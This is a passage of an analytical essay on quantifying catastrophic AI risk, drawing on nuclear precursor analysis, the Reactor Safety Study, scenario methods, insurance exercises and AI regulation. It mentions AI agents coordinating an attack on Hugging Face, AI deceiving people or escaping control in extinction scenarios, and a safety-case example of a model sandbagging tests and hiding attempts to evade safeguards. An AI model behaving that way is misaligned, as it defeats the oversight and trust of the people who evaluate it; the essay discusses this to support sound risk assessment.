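People on both sides of the AI debate also rely on older cases. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the United States created an independent nuclear regulator without waiting for a reactor to melt down, and should show the same foresight with AI. John Cochrane's comparison of AI with the last 500 technical innovations suggests instead that people can fix its dangers as they appear.

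The independent US nuclear regulator opened in 1975, nine years after the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partially melted down. It took over from an agency that also promoted nuclear power. In any case, the nuclear analogy supports preparing early for a danger but is not evidence of how large the danger from AI is.

Cochrane's 500 innovations can be treated as 500 trials without a human extinction. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.6 per cent of innovations could still cause one, which is more than the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. The record therefore can't show that even these less worried forecasters were too pessimistic. It is also relevant only if AI belongs in the same reference class as the other innovations, and people who fear AI deny that it does. Finally, people would see a record without extinctions whatever the true rate, because an extinction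 would leave nobody to record it, although philosophers disagree about how much this selection effect matters.

It is more useful to ask why a precedent turned out as it did, and whether the same causes apply to AI. Aeroplanes became safer partly because crashes were obvious, killed a limited number of people, and left wreckage for investigators to examine. Cochrane's comparison is fairly reassuring about AI-assisted fraud and break-ins, which are similar enough to crashes, but much less reassuring about a disaster that nobody notices until it is too late to correct.

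### Turning near misses into estimates

Nuclear regulators also learn from events that stop short of disaster. In 1978 a review committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of operating records in assessing risk. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

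Nuclear plants must report certain faults and shutdowns even if nobody is hurt. Reviewers screen out about 85 per cent of the reports, and analysts match each of the rest to a model of possible accidents at the plant concerned. For an event such as a power failure, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. For a fault found before it caused trouble, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at one in a million and for a "significant" precursor at one in 1,000.

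Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two emergency generators, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing, and if both fail there is a 5 per cent chance that operators won't restore power in time. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 50,000. If one generator was already broken, the probability is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. The core survives in both cases, but the second event is fifty times as serious.

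A loss of outside power at the South Texas nuclear plant in July 2024 had a four in a million chance of causing core damage. It was one of ten precursors that year, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Counting precursors would therefore have been a poor guide to the risk, and the same may well be true of AI incidents. The NRC also uses the events to improve its models, for example by correcting how they treat a single cause that disables several components.

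The programme works because engineers broadly agree on how a reactor core gets damaged. Jackson and colleagues point out that for catastrophic AI risks, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers. Analysts could start with a narrower outcome, such as agents taking control of another company's systems, where it is easier to list the safeguards that would have to fail.

They would also need reports of near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting them. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by actual harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before any harm occurs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition that includes near misses and depends on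 what companies have claimed about their systems' safety. It concedes that relying on those claims would encourage companies to claim as little as possible.

Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve records of what an agent did, any changes to its task or permissions, and the safeguards and approvals in place. To estimate risk as the NRC does, analysts would also need to know which safeguards failed, which held, how long the weakness lasted, and how many similar runs had no incident. Each report would have to identify the exact version of the AI system so that analysts didn't combine trials of different systems.

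Reports would also have to explain what ended each incident, which METR could only partly do for the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but many of them, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same time early on 12 July. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, but doesn't know what. If it was a safeguard, analysts could estimate how likely it is to work next time, but if it was a coincidence, they should not count on it when estimating how much further the attack could have gone.

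## Scenarios: what can be concluded without a probability

Analysts usually use a scenario to approach questions about events that never happened, such as how much further the Hugging Face attack could have gone. A scenario is a description of a course of events, and it includes no probability unless its author adds one. SaferAI used scenarios only as the first step of a calculation, but many analysts stop at the description.

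A scenario can support some firm conclusions without a probability. If each step is possible and none rules out a later one, the outcome is possible. A scenario can also expose a gap in a defence. Suppose hospital managers talk through a week without their computers and discover that the only printed list of emergency phone numbers is three years old. That fault is real whether the chance of such a week is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Finally, a scenario can test a plan under stated conditions. For example, a hospital with two days of generator fuel will run out of fuel in any three-day power cut. None of this is a reason to think the events are likely, though people often think so after reading a vivid account of them.

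### Why detail misleads

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric means were 0.14 per cent for suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for invasion and suspension together.

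These can't both be right, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. In symbols, P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it more natural to judge how likely the suspension would be if Russia had already invaded, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the two events together.

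Each person in Istanbul saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the result doesn't show which of the two figures was wrong. In a similar test, one group of students gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and another gave a 3.1 per cent chance to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Some of the first group may not have thought of earthquakes, and so estimated too low. A scenario can therefore be a good reason to raise an estimate of the outcome, but it is never a reason to rate the detailed story as more likely than the outcome, however it comes about.

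The month-by-month detail of AI 2027 made its story more vivid, but each addition could only lower the probability that events would go exactly that way. A long argument can therefore seem too probable when told as a story, but, as Carlsmith's critics pointed out, it may seem too improbable when people split it into premises and multiply their probabilities.

Asking for counts instead of percentages makes people less likely to rate a specific outcome as more common than a broader one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65 per cent of students gave it the higher figure. This fell to 25 per cent when students estimated how many men out of 100 were in each group, and to 11 per cent when they also estimated how many were over 55. Someone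 judging an AI scenario could likewise imagine 1,000 possible futures and estimate how many contain the catastrophe before estimating how many reach it by the route described.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND looked for a scenario in which humanity could not survive. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, so one good counterexample would refute the hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed and set aside whether it would try.

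They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out to target them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

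The team thought people could survive an acceleration of ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

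An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. Researchers can test for some of these. If the analysis is right, a system that clearly lacks one of them can't succeed by these routes, and that conclusion doesn't require a probability.

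The nuclear finding is fairly solid because it depends on numbers of warheads and areas of land, which don't change with the AI's intelligence. But it applies only to nuclear weapons used alone. The report also notes that a less lethal pathogen might be enough if someone fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a more intelligent adversary has no reason to keep to the three methods RAND considered. It also thought RAND had overlooked an easier first step, which is to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. One commenter replied that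 RAND had deliberately limited its scope to methods of killing everyone.

The Rotterdam ratio is a poor guide to how much force an AI would need, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. But the objection about scope is sound. One coherent scenario is enough to show that extinction is possible, but to show that it is impossible, one would have to rule out every scenario, including those nobody has thought of.

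Vermeer also recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. The scenarios support these measures well, because each measure makes a route to extinction harder for anyone who might try it. He opposes shutting down AI development on the grounds that people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The scenarios provide little support for this argument, because it depends on comparing those benefits with a risk whose probability the study did not estimate.

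### Storylines in climate science

Climate scientists have a stricter test of whether a scenario is coherent. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically self-consistent course of past events or plausible future ones. Researchers give it no probability in advance, and study what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible. They do this partly because climate models share structural errors and often disagree about regional changes, so the spread of their results is not a reliable probability distribution.

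One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps. On 8 October 2011 a cold front brought heavy snow. Two days later a warm front and a narrow band of very moist air brought rain, which fell on the melting snow. Floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Forecasters missed the event because their models did not capture a local air circulation that greatly increased the rain on one side of a valley.

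A storyline for a warmer climate can start from the same weather pattern and add the expected physical effects of warming. Warmer air carries more moisture, so more rain would reach the mountains. Such events should become rarer in autumn but more common in winter, when frozen ground would send more water straight into the rivers, though colder snow would also take more heat to melt. An engineer can use this storyline to decide which parts of a valley to protect without knowing whether the flood comes once in 50 years or once in 500.

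New York's experience suggests how far such scenarios can influence decisions. A 1995 report warned that a hurricane could flood the subway, and later studies simulated particular storms. The city still opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later, and it didn't reopen until 2017. But the transport authority had used the studies to plan for emergencies, and it removed signalling equipment from the tunnels before the storm. Most of the subway was running again within a week. Without these preparations, that might have taken a month.

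Shepherd and colleagues explain the difference mainly by psychology, since people seldom spend heavily on a danger outside their experience. The two decisions also had different requirements. The authority could move the equipment once a storm was on its way, but flood protection for the station had to be justified years in advance, and whether it was worth the cost depended partly on how often such floods happen.

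*Event-based storylines to address climate risk* (Sillmann, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) connects this approach to the stress tests that emergency planners already use. AI analysts can copy the method, but they have no equivalent of atmospheric physics for checking which storylines are consistent. They can sometimes rely on precedent instead. Swiss civil protection planners prepare three storylines of increasing severity for each kind of danger, and Shepherd and colleagues suggest that a storyline can carry a label such as "worldwide at least one similar event occurred before". A scenario in which AI agents coordinate to break into another company's systems has met that description since July 2026.

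### Testing a plan against many futures

In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts start with a proposed plan rather than a disaster. They use a computer to test the plan in many possible futures and look for those in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend the method when the future is too uncertain for a best estimate to be much use.

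They often compare plans by their regret, which *Robust decision-making* (2025), a university lecture, describes as the "cost" of choosing incorrectly. For each future,

regret = benefit of the best available policy − benefit of the chosen policy

Suppose a company can release an AI system to everyone at once or to vetted customers first. The benefits below, in millions of dollars, are invented.

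| Future | Benefit: everyone at once | Benefit: vetted customers first | Regret: everyone at once | Regret: vetted customers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little misuse | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Some misuse, quickly stopped | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Severe misuse | −400 | −50 | 350 | 0 |

Releasing to everyone is better in two of the three futures, but its largest regret is 350, compared with 30 for starting with vetted customers. A company that wants to minimize its largest regret should therefore start with vetted customers.

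The table also shows how much the company needs to know about probabilities. If severe misuse has more than about an 8 per cent chance, starting with vetted customers gives the higher average benefit, however the remaining probability is divided. If the chance is below about 3 per cent, releasing to everyone gives the higher average benefit. Two managers who put the chance at 15 and 60 per cent don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose to start with vetted customers.

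A real study, as Lempert explains, replaces the three futures with thousands or even millions of model runs. An algorithm then searches for what the failures have in common. In this example, the algorithm might find that immediate release fails mainly when the company takes more than two weeks to block a new kind of misuse. The company could then work on blocking misuse faster and test the improved plan. Lempert's own example is a 2016 transport plan for the Sacramento region, which had to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict greenhouse gas targets.

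All the runs share one model's structure, however. If the model assumes that attackers never change their methods, even a million runs won't reveal which plans fail when attackers do change them. The regret rule's weakness is that it ignores how likely each future is. Suppose we add a fourth row to the table, an epidemic in which immediate release brings a benefit of 900 and starting with vetted customers brings 400. The largest regret from starting with vetted customers rises to 500, so the rule now selects releasing to everyone, even if the chance of the epidemic is one in a million.

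### Asking insurers to price an AI disaster

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, which makes it hard to insure against an AI catastrophe. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the American government deal with this as it deals with terrorism. Under a law passed after the September 11 attacks, the government shares extreme terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them, and only small insurers can decline to answer.

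The Treasury specifies the scenarios in detail. In one, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres north-east. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider.

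The Treasury's scenario assumes that the hazard in Benthall's risk formula has happened, so an insurer has to estimate only exposure and vulnerability. If it covers 200 buildings in the contaminated area, worth $10 million each, and expects to pay 30 per cent of their value, it would pay $600 million. If it also covers 500 businesses that each lose $20,000 a day for 60 days, it would pay another $600 million, for a total of $1.2 billion.

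The attack would cost the insurer $1.2 billion whether its yearly chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million. The expected yearly loss is $1.2 million in the first case and $1,200 in the second, so the insurer can't set a price from the scenario alone, but it can check whether it has enough money to cover the full loss.

Regulators would learn roughly how much of a disaster's cost would fall on the government and which conditions make the disaster worse. They could also calculate how likely a disaster must be for a precaution to pay for itself. If a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would save $600 million in a disaster, it is worth buying when the yearly probability of that disaster is above one in 300. Carpenter and colleagues think the written scenarios would be valuable even if the loss estimates were poor, because they prompt people to think of countermeasures. The terrorism programme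 costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster might be global, or that one failure might set off others, which could make the exercise much harder. They reply that a bioweapon or a cyberattack does similar damage with or without AI, so insurers could reuse much of what they know. This is persuasive for scenarios that specify the physical damage, but less so for a fault that affects every user of one AI system, because insurers often don't know which systems their customers use. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies this lack of information as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, and reports that insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. Insurers' figures would also omit most uninsured harm, and their records would not help them price human extinction.

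### Who chooses the scenarios

An agency that picks one disaster a year also influences which dangers officials think about. If it chose bioweapons three years running, officials would have losses and countermeasures worked out in detail for bioweapons but not for a financial collapse. Shepherd and colleagues value storylines partly because people respond more to vivid events than to statistics, but that response also makes a badly chosen scenario more harmful. Lempert (2020) notes that when experts choose scenarios, their choices can be biased and can miss the best small set.

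Carpenter and colleagues expect insurers to be a calming influence, because underwriters would give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise provides little evidence for this, since insurers mainly have to report losses, even for scenarios they think are absurd. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion, and a reader who sees that number without a probability may well become more alarmed.

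An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to solving this problem. It proposes that underwriters estimate both the loss and the probability of each scenario, then revise their estimates as real events occur. The scenario writers would be independent of the underwriters, so neither group could adjust its work to suit the other's. Several categories of risk would go through the process in parallel, and the agency would publish each scenario with its estimates before starting the next.

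These safeguards should make it harder for one favourite disaster to dominate. But the paper also recommends scenarios rich in causal detail, which help underwriters estimate damage but may also raise their estimates of probability. In Istanbul, the group with the more detailed version gave the higher figures. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner in Atlanta on that Tuesday is practically zero, so a useful probability has to cover a class of similar attacks. It would be safer to give underwriters the full story when they estimate the loss, and ask a separate group for the probability of the broader class.

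Scenario writers who are independent of the underwriters can still favour the dangers they already worry about. Lempert prefers to derive scenarios from the analysis, for example by searching for what a plan's failures have in common. That removes some of the discretion, but it requires an existing model, and the modeller has chosen what goes into it. For AI disasters that nobody can yet simulate, the agency could at least publish the scenarios it rejected, with its reasons, so that outsiders could argue for including them.

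## Where quantified risk is required: nuclear power, workplace law and AI rules

American nuclear regulators relied on chosen accident scenarios long before anyone suggested using them for AI disasters. They picked a set of "design basis accidents", such as a sudden loss of cooling water, and required each reactor to withstand them with generous engineering margins and several independent layers of protection. They did not have to estimate how likely any of these accidents was. In the 1960s, the manufacturer General Electric argued that the set overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

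The pressure for numbers came largely from a public relations problem. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Opponents of nuclear power made good use of this study. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show that such an accident was extremely unlikely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the regulator's own historian, describes the early attempts to show this.

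| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of a serious accident per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A poll of experts | About 1 in 1 million |
| Mid-1960s | A small amount of operating data | No more than 1 in 500 |
| Mid-1960s | Judgement, failure data and diagrams of reactor systems | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 trillion |
| 1974 | Draft of the Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 17,000 |

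The estimates were too far apart to be much use, even allowing for some differences in the kind of accident they refer to. The limit of 1 in 500 meant that a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. At the pessimistic end of the next row, a single reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC published neither figure.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Some officials wanted the study to help them regulate reactors better, while others mainly wanted reassurance. One commissioner, James Ramey, joked that he was against the study if it showed a single death. Rasmussen gave a rough risk estimate of one in a million before doing much of the analysis, and Ramey then agreed to the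 full project in May 1973.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC had replaced the AEC by the time the study appeared. Rasmussen's team built event trees and fault trees using data on pumps, valves, pipes and human error. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

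Commercial reactors of this kind had run for only about 200 reactor-years, all without a core melting. By the 3/*n* rule, that record could only rule out a yearly chance of a meltdown above 1.5 per cent, or one in 67, per reactor. The study's figure was 300 times smaller, so nearly all of the reassurance came from the model.

Most people read only the executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from plane crashes, dam failures and meteorites. It put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill 1,000 people at one in a million, the same as for a meteorite. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or thousands in total. Rasmussen's team explained that they had no long-term figures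 for the other kinds of disaster, but readers who looked only at the graphs would not have seen the cancer estimate.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method was sound but could not tell whether the total was too high or too low. The study left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised the total. It also dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once, which probably lowered the total. Lewis and colleagues doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study reported.

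The reviewers were sure only that the uncertainty was larger than the study stated. The study had allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction in its probabilities, and the reviewers called such ranges "greatly understated". They also found it very hard to follow any one calculation through the report, which had made the work difficult for outside experts to check. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

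The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 by withdrawing its endorsement of the executive summary and announcing that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable (NRC 1979). Staff could still use the study's method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history that shares the study's title, one official recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

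Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of cooling water and operator errors. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the dramatic accidents on the regulators' list. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities still didn't reflect this. One accident can't confirm the study's whole ranking of risks, but the NRC would have done well to act on this finding even while it distrusted the study's estimate of the total risk.

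The study's total has not held up especially well for reactors in general. Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted past core-melt accidents worldwide and estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years. That rate is 5.4 times the study's, just outside its factor-of-five uncertainty. The comparison is rough because their count rests on few accidents and the study covered only the American water-cooled designs of its time. Rose and Sweeting also had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes none. They found little or no evidence that learning from accidents had made the industry safer, whereas the study's summary had predicted that experience would make later reactors safer.

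### Calculations alongside engineering rules

After Three Mile Island, two official investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic analysis, and the NRC gradually brought it back. The agency's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) set a policy of using the analysis wherever the methods and data were good enough, but as a complement to the older engineering rules.

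Suppose a rule requires two emergency generators in case one fails. A probabilistic analysis might find that both draw fuel from the same tank, so that one blocked pipe would stop them both, and the NRC could then add a requirement. The analysis might also show that another rule reduces risk by almost nothing, and the NRC could relax it. But a plant's owner could not omit the containment building just because a calculation suggested that a core melt was very unlikely. The NRC calls this policy of never relying completely on one safeguard "defence in depth". This policy also protects the public if the analysts have left something out of their model.

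The NRC had numerical safety goals too, but it used them to judge general requirements, not to decide whether to license a particular plant. When a commenter asked it to use the goals to exempt plants from unnecessary rules, it refused.

The NRC acknowledged that its analysts did not yet have a well-developed way to model how management affects safety, or operators who take a harmful action rather than merely omit a useful one. In a 1991 study of five plants, it advised caution about any estimate of core damage below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because analysts might not have considered every event. The NRC also did not want fault trees used everywhere. Accidents with medical radiation usually involve a simple device and human error, so simpler methods can be good enough.

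### The benzene decision

The NRC decided for itself how much weight to give these calculations, but the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had less choice. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers who had breathed much more of it than the old limit allowed. OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

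The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in July 1980 by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority held that before issuing a rule, OSHA must find that a workplace poses a "significant risk" that the rule would reduce. Justice Stevens wrote that this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count as significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

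OSHA already had an estimate that might have met this standard. An industry witness had estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career that is 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is much closer to Stevens's second example than to his first. OSHA could have argued that even this risk was too high to tolerate. Instead it declined to rely on the estimate, saying that it could not quantify the benefits precisely and had to choose the most protective level. OSHA had therefore not taken a position on how large the risk was, as the decision required.

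The four dissenting justices would have upheld the limit. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept AFL-CIO v American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Marshall argued that the law did not require OSHA to find a significant risk. A law-review comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the decision a "major setback" for the agency. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) warned that if courts treated climate rules the same way, agencies would have to choose between doing nothing and pretending to be more certain than they were. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study shows that agencies can be tempted to overstate their certainty.

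The decision delayed the benzene limit. OSHA set the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, this time with a quantitative risk assessment. By the industry witness's upper estimate, nine years of exposure at the old levels would cause about three deaths among the 30,000 workers, and the number would be higher if OSHA's fears were right. It is harder to say how many other rules the decision delayed. Environmental Law Reporter (1992) describes a later case in which an appeals court criticised limits that OSHA had set for many air contaminants at once. OSHA had added safety factors to allow for uncertainty, but it used different factors for different substances and did not explain how it had chosen them. The court compared this with OSHA's vague claims about the benefits of the benzene limit. It is reasonable to ask an agency to explain its choice, but doing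 so for every chemical takes a lot of work.

### What the AI rules require

In Europe, companies now have to estimate risks from AI, but they don't have to use numbers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. It covers systemic risk, which in EU law means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with this risk.

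A company that signs the code must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. This is close to a legal requirement for a formal model, but the estimate doesn't have to be numerical. A company can give a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, or ranges of numbers.

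The words "state of the art" could make the requirement stricter over time. The code allows a company to report its result in one word, such as "moderate". But if methods like SaferAI's became standard, a company that chose that word after an hour of staff discussion could hardly claim to have used the best available method.

However, the estimate may not affect the decision to release a model. Companies must sort their models into measurable tiers by capability, but adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them.

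Capabilities are a sensible basis for the tiers because companies can test them. But a tier based only on capabilities doesn't reflect how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do, which were the quantities SaferAI's experts disagreed about most. The code partly allows for such gaps by requiring a safety margin. Companies setting the margin have to consider how their tests might understate a model's abilities, how people might get round the safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The Reactor Safety Study might have given wider ranges if its authors had been able to check the accuracy of earlier assessments.

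The code also invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that the data don't yet allow companies to assess fully. In those cases, companies should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, so they can't omit a danger just because nobody has measured it. A company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. OSHA tried to put a similar burden on industry in its carcinogen policy, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because Congress had not given it that power. The Court pointed out that Congress had done so for some other toxic substances, so the obstacle was the particular law rather than a general principle.

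Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's obligations on these companies. Because the wording is so flexible, effective enforcement depends heavily on whether its staff can recognise a poor risk estimate. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the whole Act.

OSHA needed evidence before it could make its rule, whereas California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, but they don't have to state a probability. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to a dilemma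 in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Singer and colleagues report that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Both laws could help build an incident record like the one nuclear analysts already have, though neither turns that record into an estimate of risk.

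A draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in 2026 goes further than SB 53, using the same thresholds to decide when the government can stop a model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes the procedure, based on reporting by Politico. Independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay, would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a catastrophe involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

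The bill defines the size of the harm exactly but its probability only vaguely. Suppose one model has a 90 per cent chance of causing 60 deaths next month, and another has a 1 per cent chance of causing 100,000. Expected deaths are 54 for the first and 1,000 for the second. A judge could presumably suspend the first model, but might not consider a 1 per cent chance a "foreseeable, imminent risk". The word "imminent" could also exclude a danger that builds up over years. The justices who struck down the benzene limit were less demanding on this point, stressing that OSHA need not wait for deaths before acting.

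### Arguing that a system is safe

A company that signs the EU code agrees to explain to regulators in detail why a model's risks are acceptable, and to describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company has to persuade the regulator, but the code doesn't require it to calculate a probability.

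A safety case for an AI system might start with the claim that criminals can't use it to break into hospitals' computers. The company could argue that the system lacks the necessary skill, that its safeguards would block the request anyway, and that staff would notice and stop anyone who got past them. It would support these arguments with test results, attempts by hired experts to defeat the safeguards, and drills that time how fast staff respond. If the first argument is sound, nobody has to guess how many criminals would try. A critic can also challenge one argument at a time, as with Carlsmith's premises.

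The main weakness is that a safety case can list several good arguments without showing how likely they are to fail together. Suppose it makes three arguments, based on tests, safeguards and drills, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent. But the system may have deliberately performed badly in the tests, hidden its attempts to get round the safeguards, and behaved well during the drills. If such a deception is the only way any of the arguments can be wrong, and it undermines all three at once, the chance that all three are wrong is 10 per cent. A reader who sees only the arguments might not notice the difference.

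The people who write a safety case usually also want the system to pass. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a long flying record meant the aircraft was safe. Quantified assessments can have the same problem. Harold Lewis told the NRC that the Reactor Safety Study's summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been presented as a summary of the study.

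AI companies also tend to end their arguments with a verbal rating. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, use terms like "very low" for the danger that its models will act harmfully on their own. Such a rating can fairly summarise a careful argument, but people may read very different probabilities into it. When the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, it also called the risk from nuclear power "very low". The study estimated that a person living near a reactor had a one-in-five-billion chance of dying in a reactor accident each year. It also implied that 100 reactors had, between them, a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year, or about 14 per cent over 30 years. A reader could easily agree that the first risk is "very low" but not the second.

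### What reactor analysts had to work with

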